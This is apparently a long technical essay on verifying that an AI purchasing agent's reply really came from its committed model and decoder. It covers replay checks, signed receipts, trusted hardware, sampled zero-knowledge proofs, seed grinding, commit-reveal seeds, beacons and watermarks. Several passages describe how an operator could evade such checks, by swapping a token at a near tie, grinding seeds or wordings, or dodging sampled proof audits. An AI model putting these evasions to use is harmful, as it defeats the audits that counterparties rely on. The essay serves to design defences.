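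The counterpart shouldn't replace those measurements with a formula. One version of Token-DiFR treats rounding as normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.08 in one of its settings. A gap of 0.4 is then five standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million tokens. Yet in the Llama tests, about one honest token in 10,000 had a gap above 1.9, which would be practically impossible under that formula.

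The top-p filter may explain some of these large honest gaps. If a token is at the edge of the filter, rounding can let it in on one machine and keep it out on the other. If that token also drew a large noise value, one machine picks it and the other picks a token with a much lower total. In the same tests, the checker's filters would have removed about four in 10,000 honest tokens, which gives an infinite gap, so even an infinite gap doesn't prove dishonesty. The manufacturer and the supplier could avoid this problem by turning the filters off for the final reply and letting the agent choose only among the three permitted words.

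Near ties cause the opposite problem, because there a false reply leaves hardly any gap. If "accept" has a total of 2.31 and "counter" has 2.30, the manufacturer can send either and blame rounding. The two sides could agree on a gap above which the manufacturer forfeits its deposit, but any such limit lets it get away with false replies below it. With the purchasing agent's logits at temperature 1, the formulas for Gumbel noise give the share of seeds that leave the top two totals this close:

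| Gap at which the deposit is forfeit | Seeds that leave the top two replies closer than this |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 27% |

With a higher limit, fewer honest manufacturers are penalized for rounding, but more orders are open to cheating. If the seed is public before the supplier buys steel, both sides can compute the margin in advance. They could agree that the agent moves to the next seed on the list whenever the margin is below 0.5. With greedy decoding, the margin depends only on the logits. In the example it is always 0.5, so a false "counter" would always leave a gap of that size.

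An agent that reasons before it replies gives the manufacturer many more near ties to exploit. If 99% of tokens match in honest runs, the supplier's replay would pick a different token at about 100 places in a 10,000-token text. The manufacturer could look for these places, substitute the second choice at one place at a time, and let the model finish the text each time, until a version ends in "counter". The record would then contain one deliberate mismatch among about 100 ordinary ones, and its gap would be no larger than theirs. Karvonen and colleagues tested faults that recur throughout a text, which are much easier to find than a single well-chosen token.

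Exact replay would catch this trick, because honest decoding would produce no mismatches. But it requires matching hardware and software, and repeatable output. If the two sides can't arrange this for the whole conversation, they can arrange it for the final step described earlier, a one-word answer to an agreed form. The supplier would then have to check only one token, and there would be no reasoning in which the manufacturer could hide a change.

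## Can the decoding be checked when weights and prompts are secret?

To check a token by replay, the supplier needs the weights, the context and, if the agent samples, the seed. If the manufacturer rents a closed model, the provider keeps the weights and the seed secret. The manufacturer doesn't want to reveal its instructions, which may include the highest price it would pay, and some providers hide the model's reasoning even from the manufacturer. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by one independent researcher, that replay is useless to a customer of a closed model because that customer never holds all these inputs.

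Secrecy also rules out the rehearsal, so the supplier can't work out the reply before it buys steel. It has to rely on evidence that somebody else produces:

| Evidence | What the supplier has to trust |
|---|---|
| A signed statement | Whoever signs it |
| A report from trusted hardware | The chip makers, and whoever examined the software on the chips |
| A zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics, the program that checks the proof, and the published fingerprint of the model |
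| The verdict of an auditor who sees the secrets | The auditor |

### Signed statements

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. In *AEX*, Guan (2026) proposes that providers sign each reply together with a fingerprint of the request. The customer chooses whether the signature covers the whole request or only certain fields. The signature can also record that a field was absent, so a company that forwards the request can't add a setting unnoticed.

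The signature scheme helps against dishonest middlemen. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, in which 46% of the endpoints tested failed a model identity check. But if the manufacturer asks for temperature zero, the signature shows only that it asked. Guan says the scheme doesn't prove which weights the provider used, that there was no hidden prompt, or that the provider was honest. Song objects that a receipt is a statement by the party under suspicion.

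That objection is strongest when the manufacturer runs the model itself. An outside provider usually has nothing to gain from a dispute about valves, so its signature could show that nobody at the manufacturer replaced "accept" with "counter". The supplier would need to see the request to check the signature, so signatures work better for a one-word answer to an agreed form than for a negotiation with secret instructions. The manufacturer could also send the same request ten times and show only the reply it liked, since each reply would have a valid signature.

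Providers already sign some of their output, but third parties can't use these signatures to verify where the output came from. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs its models' reasoning and Google signs reasoning and tool calls, so that their own servers can recognise this output when a customer sends it back.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the version for Nvidia's B200 chips. The hardware encrypts the memory and the links between chips. It also signs a fingerprint of the software loaded at launch, using a key that traces back to the chip maker. The supplier can ask for this signed report, called an attestation, before it buys steel.

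An attestation covers the decoding rule only if the rule is fixed in the attested software. Serving programs usually read the temperature and seed from each request, so the software's fingerprint would be the same at temperature 0 and temperature 2. The manufacturer would have to load a program that always picks the token with the highest logit, whatever settings the request contains, or one that computes each seed by a fixed rule. The program could also sign fingerprints of the weights and instructions along with each reply, without revealing either. The supplier still has to know what the program does. If its code is public, the supplier can build a copy and compare its fingerprint with the attested one.

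With such a program, the supplier could rehearse again. It would send its planned message to the protected agent, read "accept", and keep the signed fingerprints of the program, weights and context. When the real reply arrives, the supplier would check that the fingerprints are the same. If they are, and the agent uses greedy decoding and repeatable arithmetic, the reply has to be "accept" again, even though the supplier has never seen the weights or the instructions. This combination appears to be untested, since the published measurements deal with speed.

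The protection slows generation only slightly if engineers set it up well. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured a throughput loss of 1% to 3% on B200 chips, but 30% to 40% with standard software. Much of the larger loss comes from encrypting commands to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per command. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, protection made generation 2.4 times slower. Recording the commands once and sending them as a bundle cut the slowdown to 4%.

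On the older H100, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses of 4% to 8%. Song cites another H100 measurement, which found losses of 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with a single request. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found that the loss shrank on the H200 as batches and inputs grew, and that its attestation layer added no further loss. A one-word reply processed alone would therefore have one of the larger percentage losses, but the absolute loss would be small because the reply takes very little work.

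The supplier has to trust the chip makers' signing keys, their firmware (the low-level software built into the chip) and the chip's resistance to side channels, which leak information through, for example, timing or power use. Nvidia disables precise timers and profiling tools in protected mode to limit such leaks. Anyone who extracted a signing key could forge attestations. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security without testing it. The approach also ties the manufacturer to certain chips, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

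### Proving a computation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't require trusting a chip maker. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights once. After a reply, it computes a proof that a checker can use to verify that those weights produced the reply under the stated decoding rule.

Such proofs rely on random tests of arithmetic. Rusins Freivalds described a simple one in 1977. Suppose the provider claims that

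$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\ 6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}17\\ 39\end{pmatrix}$$

The checker picks two random multipliers, say 3 and 2, after seeing the claim. Three times the top row plus twice the bottom row is (9, 14), and multiplying that by (5, 6) gives 129. The claimed answers combine to 3 × 17 + 2 × 39, which is also 129. If the provider had claimed 40 instead of 39, the total would be 131 and the claim would fail the test. In a large model, one combined sum can test thousands of rows. This checker can see the matrix, whereas a zero-knowledge proof performs similar tests on hidden numbers tied to the published fingerprint.

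Proving every step this way takes far longer than running the model, so two recent papers prove only a random sample.

### Sampled Layerwise Proofs

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a method called Sampled Layerwise Proofs. The method divides the model's computation into chunks, and the provider commits to the numbers that pass between them so it can't change them later. A random draw then decides which chunks the provider must prove. The provider must always prove the first and last chunks, which connect the computation to the prompt and the answer.

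The provider proved the first and last of Llama-2-70B's 163 chunks and three of the 161 in between. Committing and proving took 21 minutes. Checking took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights. Running the model in the whole-number arithmetic that the proof requires took another 13.5 hours, and the text was limited to eight tokens.

The model decodes greedily, and the last chunk includes the choice of the top token. If the manufacturer changed "accept" to "counter" at the end, the check would always fail. But the manufacturer could alter the numbers inside one middle chunk so that the later chunks, computed honestly, lead to "counter". The proof would catch this tampering only if that chunk was among the three drawn, a chance of 3 in 161, or 1.9%. Lim and Yong calculate that it would take 37 independent audits of the same tampering to reach a 50% chance of catching it, but a manufacturer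 that cheats on one large order may face only one audit.

They also measured a weakness in what they call deterministic sampling, which here means choosing chunks, not tokens, by a fixed rule. If the rule depends only on the provider's own commitments, the provider can compute in advance which chunks it will have to prove, then slightly change a false number and try again until the rule selects none of the chunks it has tampered with. When two of 25 chunks are false and ten are drawn at random, a single draw should catch the cheat 65% of the time, but the provider escaped after three attempts on average. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, so even a check that caught 99.9% of cheats would take only about 12.5 seconds to evade. The remedy is to choose the chunks with randomness from outside the provider, after it has registered a single set of commitments for the request.

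The prototype doesn't hide the weights completely, so it isn't a zero-knowledge proof and wouldn't yet suit a closed model. Lim and Yong work for TrueOpen, which plans to use the method commercially.

### FlashProve-Next

Song's system aims to hide the weights, the prompts and even the shape of the model. It has four steps:

1. The provider publishes one fingerprint that covers its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, including the secret key behind the random draws.
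2. It runs the model with its usual software and records intermediate results.
3. After the reply, it commits to this record, and a random challenge selects parts of the computation and some of the generated tokens.
4. It proves that each selected part is correct within the expected rounding error and that each selected token follows the sampling rule.

A manufacturer that runs the model itself can include its instructions among the hidden prompts. Any change to them then requires a new fingerprint, which the supplier would notice. This addresses the biggest weakness of a fixed decoder, which is that the operator can rewrite the context. A manufacturer that rents the model has less control because the first version excludes user-chosen sampling settings.

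The proof for one reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time. With preparation it took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as writing the reply. Song therefore suggests proving at most 1% of replies, so that proving takes less computation than running the model. In a test with fewer random checks, the system accepted an honest reply and rejected 13 attacks, including compressed weights, an altered hidden prompt and a reply edited after the computation. There is not yet a full argument that the faster version of the system reveals nothing secret.

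### When one altered token is enough

These guarantees are meant for a provider that saves money by running a cheaper model. At the default threshold of 0.5, the system can accept a reply in which just under half of the tokens break the sampling rule. Song explicitly excludes a provider that runs the full computation but makes small changes to the output, and one that redraws its own random number until it gets a result it wants. A manufacturer that wants to escape an order may need to change only one token, which the system would tolerate.

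Stricter thresholds need more random checks. If a fraction $s$ of the tokens is false, then $k$ independent checks all miss them with probability $(1-s)^k$. Song allows for a provider that makes up to $2^{64}$ attempts and wants its overall chance of success to stay below $2^{-40}$. With half of that allowance reserved for other errors, the requirement is

$$2^{64}(1-s)^k \le 2^{-41}$$

The system applies the same number of checks to the tokens, the computation that produced them, and the processing of the input. The last two rows below extend the paper's formula and assume cost grows in proportion to the number of checks.

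| Threshold | Checks of each kind | Total checks | Cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 7,242 | 21,726 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 72,745 | 218,235 | 693 |

To be sure of catching one false token in a 1,000-token reply, the supplier must meet the threshold in the last row. The 450-second proof used a faster mode with 153 checks, because an outside party supplied the random challenge. Multiplying its time by 693 gives more than three and a half days of GPU time, even for a very small model. The random checks would test each of the 1,000 tokens about 73 times on average, so testing every token once would take less computation.

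Checking every token still wouldn't be enough if the computation threshold stayed at 0.5. The manufacturer could alter one layer's output so that the sampling rule, correctly applied, picks "counter". No token would break the rule, and the altered layer would be only a small part of the computation. When the final step generates only one word and an end marker, the default threshold would catch a false word because it is half of the generated tokens, but an altered layer could still go undetected.

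Near ties also leave the provider some freedom, as they do in replay. The purchasing agent should answer "counter" on 33% of orders. Song estimates that a provider could pass off "counter" as an honest draw on up to about 33.3% of orders if the model computes its logits in FP32, but on 41% to 57% if it uses BF16. Song therefore requires FP32 for this step.

### Proving the whole of one decision

For a single important decision, the provider could prove every layer instead of a sample. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this, and its proof covers every generated token, the point where the text stops, and either greedy decoding or sampling from an agreed seed. One GPU took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model. However, each proof reveals some information about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model's weights. Sable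 is therefore meant for open-weight models or for auditors.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a separate system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. By default it proves one token, the greedy choice after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. That is close to what the supplier needs for a one-word answer to an agreed form. For a model with 400 billion parameters, it handles about 111 tokens per second on one H100 in batches of 24, or roughly nine seconds per full-length text. Song says FlashProve doesn't handle hidden prompts, but the form and its fixed instructions needn't be secret.

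Both systems prove a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, which sometimes picks a different token from the original model. Sable's top token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles, and FlashProve's differed at 7% to 9% of positions. The manufacturer should therefore use the whole-number version for the real decision too, because an honest reply from the original model might have no valid proof.

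### An auditor who sees the secrets

The provider could instead show the weights, prompts and seed to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor could then use exact replay or Token-DiFR on the disputed order and tell the supplier only whether the reply was genuine. The auditor could examine the decisive token directly, which avoids the problem of random checks, and could work on the provider's own machines, which would remove the rounding differences between chips. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers adopt standard sampling methods, which would make such audits easier.

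The supplier has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, particularly if the manufacturer pays for the audit. The auditor also needs a record that nobody could have rewritten after the dispute began. With every reply, the manufacturer could send the supplier a fingerprint of the context, settings and reply, then show the auditor the full record on request.

An audit after the fact can't give the supplier its steel money back, but a penalty could deter cheating in the same way as Eigen Labs' deposit, except that an audit may miss a false reply. Let $a$ be the chance that someone audits a false reply, $p$ the chance that the audit detects it, $F$ the penalty and $g$ the gain from cheating. If the manufacturer cares only about its average profit and keeps the gain even when caught, Lim and Yong's condition for deterring it is

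$$a\,p\,F > g$$

Suppose steel prices have fallen and a false "counter" would save the manufacturer $1,000 on a $50,000 order. If an auditor examines 5% of orders at random and detects 95% of false replies, the penalty has to exceed

$$\frac{\$1{,}000}{0.05 \times 0.95} \approx \$21{,}053$$

The $21,053 penalty is 42% of the order's value, but a deposit could cover it. If the chance of detection were 3 in 161 instead of 95%, the penalty would have to exceed $1.07 million, which few valve buyers would agree to. Even the smaller penalty would cost an honest manufacturer about $10.50 per order on average if 1% of audits wrongly judged an honest reply false.

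The penalty can be much smaller if the supplier chooses which orders to audit. It has no reason to question an "accept", so it could request an audit whenever it receives a "counter" or a refusal. Every false "counter" would then be audited, and a penalty just above $1,053 would be enough. To stop the supplier from disputing every unwelcome reply, the contract could make it pay for audits that find nothing wrong. The contract should also treat failure to open the records by a deadline as a failed audit, because a manufacturer that has cheated would otherwise withhold them to avoid the penalty.

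## Who picks the seed, and can an agent commit to a probability?

An audit can confirm that a reply came from a particular seed, but not why the manufacturer chose it. Suppose the manufacturer wants to get out of an order. It privately runs its agent with one seed after another until the agent refuses, then announces that seed as the one it used. Cryptographers call this grinding. The reply follows from the weights, the context and the seed, so it would pass both exact replay and the test by Karvonen and colleagues.

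At temperature 1, the purchasing agent refuses with probability 0.122. If an outcome has probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ seeds produces it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

| Seeds tried | Chance of finding "refuse" | Chance of finding "counter" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 33% |
| 5 | 48% | 87% |
| 20 | 93% | Over 99.9% |

For a one-word reply, the logits don't depend on the seed, so the manufacturer can run the model once and redraw only the noise for each seed. If the agent reasons first, each seed needs a full run. At the 5 cents a run assumed earlier, finding a refusal would take about eight runs and cost 41 cents on average.

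Grinding doesn't hurt a supplier that can run the agent and gets the seed before it buys steel, because it sees the output "refuse" before spending any money. Grinding can hurt a supplier that relies on the odds, because a fixed seed is evidence of fair sampling only if the manufacturer couldn't choose it.

Sealing the seed early doesn't help, because the manufacturer can search for a favorable seed before sealing it. The manufacturer may not even need to know the final context to find one. About one seed in 150 adds more than 5 to the logit for "refuse", and the model then usually picks "refuse" even if the supplier's last message shifts the other logits by 1.

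### Two sealed numbers

The two sides can instead produce the seed together:

1. Each side picks a long random number and sends the other its fingerprint.
2. When both fingerprints have arrived, each side reveals its number.
3. Each side checks the other's number against the fingerprint.
4. They add the numbers, drop any overflow, and use the result as the seed.

With numbers from 0 to 99, a 71 from the manufacturer and a 45 from the supplier add up to 116, and the last two digits give seed 16. Whatever the manufacturer picked, each of the supplier's 100 possible numbers leads to a different seed. If the supplier picked at random, all 100 seeds are therefore equally likely, even if the manufacturer didn't pick fairly. In practice, the numbers have to be far longer, so that nobody can guess them from their fingerprints. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026)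 sketches an electronic lottery in which the players and the operator add up secret numbers in the same way.

Skipping the second step and computing the seed from the fingerprints themselves would be quicker, but it would let whoever posts last work out the seed for many candidate numbers and post the fingerprint of the number that gives the seed they like best. Wang and colleagues use a hash of all the participating computers' fingerprints to choose which parts of a computation to audit. They argue that no participant can predict the choice when it posts, but the last computer to post seems able to, unless the network makes them all post at once.

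Revealing the numbers in a second step leaves a different weakness, because the side that reveals last already knows the seed and can withhold its number if it dislikes the result. A fair draw gives the manufacturer something other than "accept" 45% of the time. If the manufacturer can claim a technical fault and get one redraw, that rises to 70%. The contract should therefore say what happens when a number is missing, for example that the manufacturer's silence counts as "accept".

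Solberg uses a simpler arrangement in Sable. The client sends a fresh random number with its request, and the seed is a hash of that number, the weights' fingerprint, the prompt and the decoding settings. The server can't pick the seed, but it could refuse requests until a client's number produces a favorable one. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or send their numbers only under an agreement that requires the server to answer.

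Sable assumes that only the server might cheat. In the valve purchase, the client that sends the request is the manufacturer, so it could try different numbers until one gives the reply it wants, then send that one. If the supplier picked the number instead, it could do the same, provided it has the weights and the context. It would need fewer than two tries on average to find a number that gives "accept". When both sides have a stake in the reply, both have to contribute to the seed.

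### A function only one side can compute

Wang and colleagues assign checks with a verifiable random function (VRF), which uses a secret key to turn an input into a random-looking number. The key's owner publishes a matching public key, which lets anyone check an output but not compute one in advance. Each input has only one valid output. Blockchains use VRFs to pick who adds the next block, and some online lotteries use them to pick winners.

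The manufacturer could publish its public key once and agree that each order's seed is the VRF output for the order number and the context's fingerprint. It would then send a short proof with each reply. The supplier couldn't predict the seed, and the manufacturer couldn't change it afterwards.

The manufacturer could still grind the input, that is, keep editing it until the seed gives the result it wants. Adding a comma to its instructions changes the fingerprint and therefore the seed, so about eight harmless edits would be enough to find a refusal. Yeoh and colleagues count this among the structural limits of VRFs. If the inputs are easy to guess, the manufacturer could also generate many keys and publish the one that gives the most convenient seeds.

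Both problems disappear if the input includes a random number that the supplier picks after the manufacturer has published its key and sealed the context, because the manufacturer can't choose the input and the supplier can't compute the output. The manufacturer can also use the same key for every later order instead of sealing a new number each time. It can still refuse to reply, as it can with the sealed numbers.

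The other limit that Yeoh and colleagues stress is collusion. If a dishonest purchasing manager leaks the secret key to the supplier, the supplier can try its own numbers until the agent accepts an inflated price. The proof would be valid, and the manufacturer's auditors would see nothing unusual.

Song's FlashProve-Next, the proof system for closed models, also draws its sampling noise from a secret key that the provider commits to in advance. The client and the provider each add a random number to every request. The client's number stops the provider from passing off an old reply as new. The provider's number makes the noise differ between requests, whatever the client sends. A client that could repeat the same noise might use it to probe the model's secret logits.

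But the provider holds the key and picks its own number after seeing the request, so it can try several numbers and keep the one that produces the reply it wants. Song excludes this redrawing from the system's guarantees. The provider could probably prevent such redrawing by sending a fingerprint of its number before the client sends the request.

### A public beacon

The two sides could also let a third party determine the seed. A randomness beacon publishes a new random number at regular intervals, and nobody is supposed to know the number before its release. Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983. The two sides could define the seed in their contract as a hash of the order number and the first number the beacon publishes after noon on Friday. Neither side has to reveal anything, so neither can delay the draw.

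If the contract lets the manufacturer choose which release to use, the manufacturer can wait for one it likes. If the manufacturer can still edit the context on Friday afternoon, it can try different wordings until the published number gives the result it wants. The two sides therefore have to fix the context, the sampling settings and the exact release beforehand. Lim and Yong apply the same principle to audits. When they changed the outside random number so that it selected different parts of the computation, their checking program rejected the proof.

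The supplier also has to trust the beacon. Yeoh and colleagues point out that if everyone who runs a beacon is corrupt, users can't tell whether its numbers are fresh or were chosen long before. The operators could sell Friday's number to the manufacturer on Monday. Mixing the beacon's number with one sealed number from each side would protect an honest supplier even then, but either side could again refuse to reveal its number.

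### Proving that a draw is fresh

The supplier in the two-number scheme knows that its own number was random, so it can trust the total. An outsider, such as a tax inspector, can't rule out that the two firms agreed on both numbers the week before. Yeoh and colleagues, who work at JPMorganChase, want a draw that would convince the outsider too. Their method uses a quantum computer:

1. The latest block on a blockchain determines a set of random programs for the quantum computer. Nobody could have known the programs before that block appeared.
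2. The owner of the quantum computer runs them and posts the measured results on the blockchain before a deadline.
3. The checker scores the results. Genuine quantum measurements favour certain outputs and score about 1 under ideal conditions, while guesses score about 0. An ordinary computer could fake a good score by simulating the programs, but shouldn't be able to finish before the deadline.
4. The checker mixes the results with a second random input that the quantum computer's owner didn't know in time, such as the hash of the block that records the results.

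A passing score means the results contain randomness that didn't exist before the block. A client could still run the whole procedure several times and present the best draw, so only the first results posted after the agreed start are counted.

The security proof assumes that the people who add blocks to the blockchain behave honestly, covers only a restricted class of attackers, and relies on conjectures about what ordinary computers can't do quickly. Existing quantum computers have run the underlying test, but checking the results takes a lot of computation. For a $50,000 order between two firms that don't trust each other, two sealed numbers give each firm what it needs with almost no computation.

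### Carrying out a mixed commitment

With a seed that neither side can choose or foresee, the manufacturer can commit to a probability. In the trust game it did best by honouring its deals just over 60% of the time, because the counterpart needs no more than that to deal. Suppose the agent's decision takes one token and its instructions make it honour with probability 0.61. The order of events is then:

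1. The two sides agree on the model, the decoder, the context and a future beacon release.
2. The supplier runs the model on the context and reads off the probability of 0.61.
3. The supplier buys the steel.
4. The beacon publishes its number, and the agent replies with that number as its seed.
5. The supplier replays the reply.

The supplier checks the odds in step 2 and the draw in step 5, but when it pays for the steel, neither side knows what the agent will do. The beacon must publish its number after step 3, because the manufacturer gains from the mixture only if the supplier can't see the draw before paying.

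The manufacturer could still ignore an inconvenient draw, so it has to put up a deposit larger than the 1 it gains by breaking a deal. The contract would take the deposit only if the manufacturer's reply differs from the one the seed produces, so the manufacturer could back out without losing the deposit when the draw allows it.

Most suppliers would probably turn down a 0.61 probability that a deal is kept. Their average profit is only 0.05 per deal, and each broken deal costs them 3. Over 100 such orders, a supplier would have about a 38% chance of losing money overall. At 0.70 that chance falls to about 1%, and the manufacturer gives up only 0.09 per deal. A supplier with one large order can't average its losses over many deals, so it would do better with a published seed or greedy decoding, which let it work out the reply before it pays.

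Drawing after the fact makes more sense when the other side could exploit knowing the result beforehand. Suppose the manufacturer inspects one delivery in 20 and charges the supplier for each inspection. If the supplier knew the seed in advance, it could send faulty valves in the deliveries that wouldn't be inspected. If the manufacturer chose which deliveries to inspect, the supplier might suspect it of adding inspections to run up the bill. If the seed instead comes from a beacon release just after each delivery, the supplier can't plan around the inspections and the manufacturer can't add any.

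### A lottery over named actions

In step 2, the supplier could read the odds directly because the decision took one token. When the agent writes a letter, many different letters amount to an acceptance, and the probability of accepting is a sum over all of them:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{\text{letters that accept}}\ \prod_i p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier text})$$

A replay confirms that one letter followed from the seed, but that letter could easily have come from an agent that accepts 30% or 90% of the time. To estimate the probability of acceptance closely, the supplier would again need about 2,500 runs, costing $125, and would have to repeat them whenever the context changed.

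The manufacturer can avoid this by publishing a list of actions with their odds and using the seed to pick one before the agent writes the letter. For example, the two sides could convert the seed to a whole number from 0 to 99 and agree that 0 to 60 means "honour" and 61 to 99 means "make a counter-offer". If the number is 47, the agent has to honour the deal.

Solberg's system already picks each token in this way. It gives the most likely token a weight of 4,096 and scales the others to match, rounding to whole numbers. The purchasing agent's three replies would get 4,096, 2,484 and 914, a total of 7,494. The seed then supplies a number from 0 to 7,493:

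| Number | Reply | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4,095 | accept | 0.547 |
| 4,096 to 6,579 | counter | 0.331 |
| 6,580 to 7,493 | refuse | 0.122 |

An explicit lottery uses such a table for whole actions, with odds that the manufacturer states. The supplier can check the result by hand, without the weights, the hidden instructions or matching hardware. If the seed doesn't depend on the context, the wording no longer affects the draw, so the manufacturer can't change the result by trying different wordings.

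This removes the language model from the commitment. The model may advise on the odds beforehand and writes the letter afterwards, so its temperature and seed don't affect the decision. The contract still has to define the actions clearly enough that nobody can dispute whether a letter full of conditions honours the deal. The agent can't use anything it learns after the odds are fixed, unless the two sides agree on separate odds for each situation, such as one set for a late delivery and another for an on-time one.

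### Watermarks as keyed draws

Sampling with a secret key is already in wide commercial use for a different purpose, marking AI-generated text. Many text marks work by replacing the decoder's random numbers with numbers that only look random and are computed from the key. EU law now requires AI providers to mark the text their models generate, and around 190 signatories had joined the EU's code of practice on marking by the end of July 2026.

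A simple scheme, like the sampler described in *MirrorMark*, makes the noise depend on a secret key and the last few tokens. The decoder hashes them together with each candidate token $v$ into a number $U_v$ between 0 and 1, then applies the Gumbel-max formula as usual, so a reader sees ordinary text. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers. If the winning token had probability $p$ at temperature 1, its number averages

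$$\mathbb{E}[U] = \frac{1}{1+p}$$

compared with 0.5 for text written without the key. A token with probability 0.12 averages 0.89, while one that was almost certain to win averages barely more than 0.5. One word proves little, but the excess adds up over a long text.

Someone with the key, the weights and the full context could also predict the whole text by running this decoder in advance, unless rounding errors changed the output. To readers without the key, the agent would seem to choose at random.

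Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a method from this family, without giving formulas. When several words would fit, the key and a few preceding words determine which one the model picks. Anthropic compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice, which changes nothing for the players but lets someone who knows the digits recognise the game afterwards. The method is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text (2024), and Anthropic traces the general approach to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson. If Anthropic's version also uses some ordinary randomness, even Anthropic couldn't predict a reply exactly.

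Anthropic extended the watermark to Claude Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 on 3 November, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). It warns there that text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, and it gives the same warning for five other older models in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. In the simple scheme, greedy decoding would remove the watermark, because the decoder would never use the keyed numbers. A provider that has to watermark its text may therefore have a reason not to offer greedy decoding.

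The watermark doesn't help the supplier check a decision. It shows only that Claude was probably involved in writing a text, and it is unreliable on short passages, so a one-word reply would give almost no evidence. Light editing probably leaves it in place, so the manufacturer could change "accept" to "counter" in a long letter and the letter would still pass detection. Anthropic has also limited detection to a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and for some companies that have to check their own output.

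A keyed sampler could work like a sealed seed if the provider published a fingerprint of the key in advance and revealed the key after the deal. Anyone with the weights and the context could then replay the draw. But revealing a watermark key would let other people forge the watermark, so the provider would need a separate key for each commitment, or a proof like Song's that the sampler used the right key without revealing the key itself.
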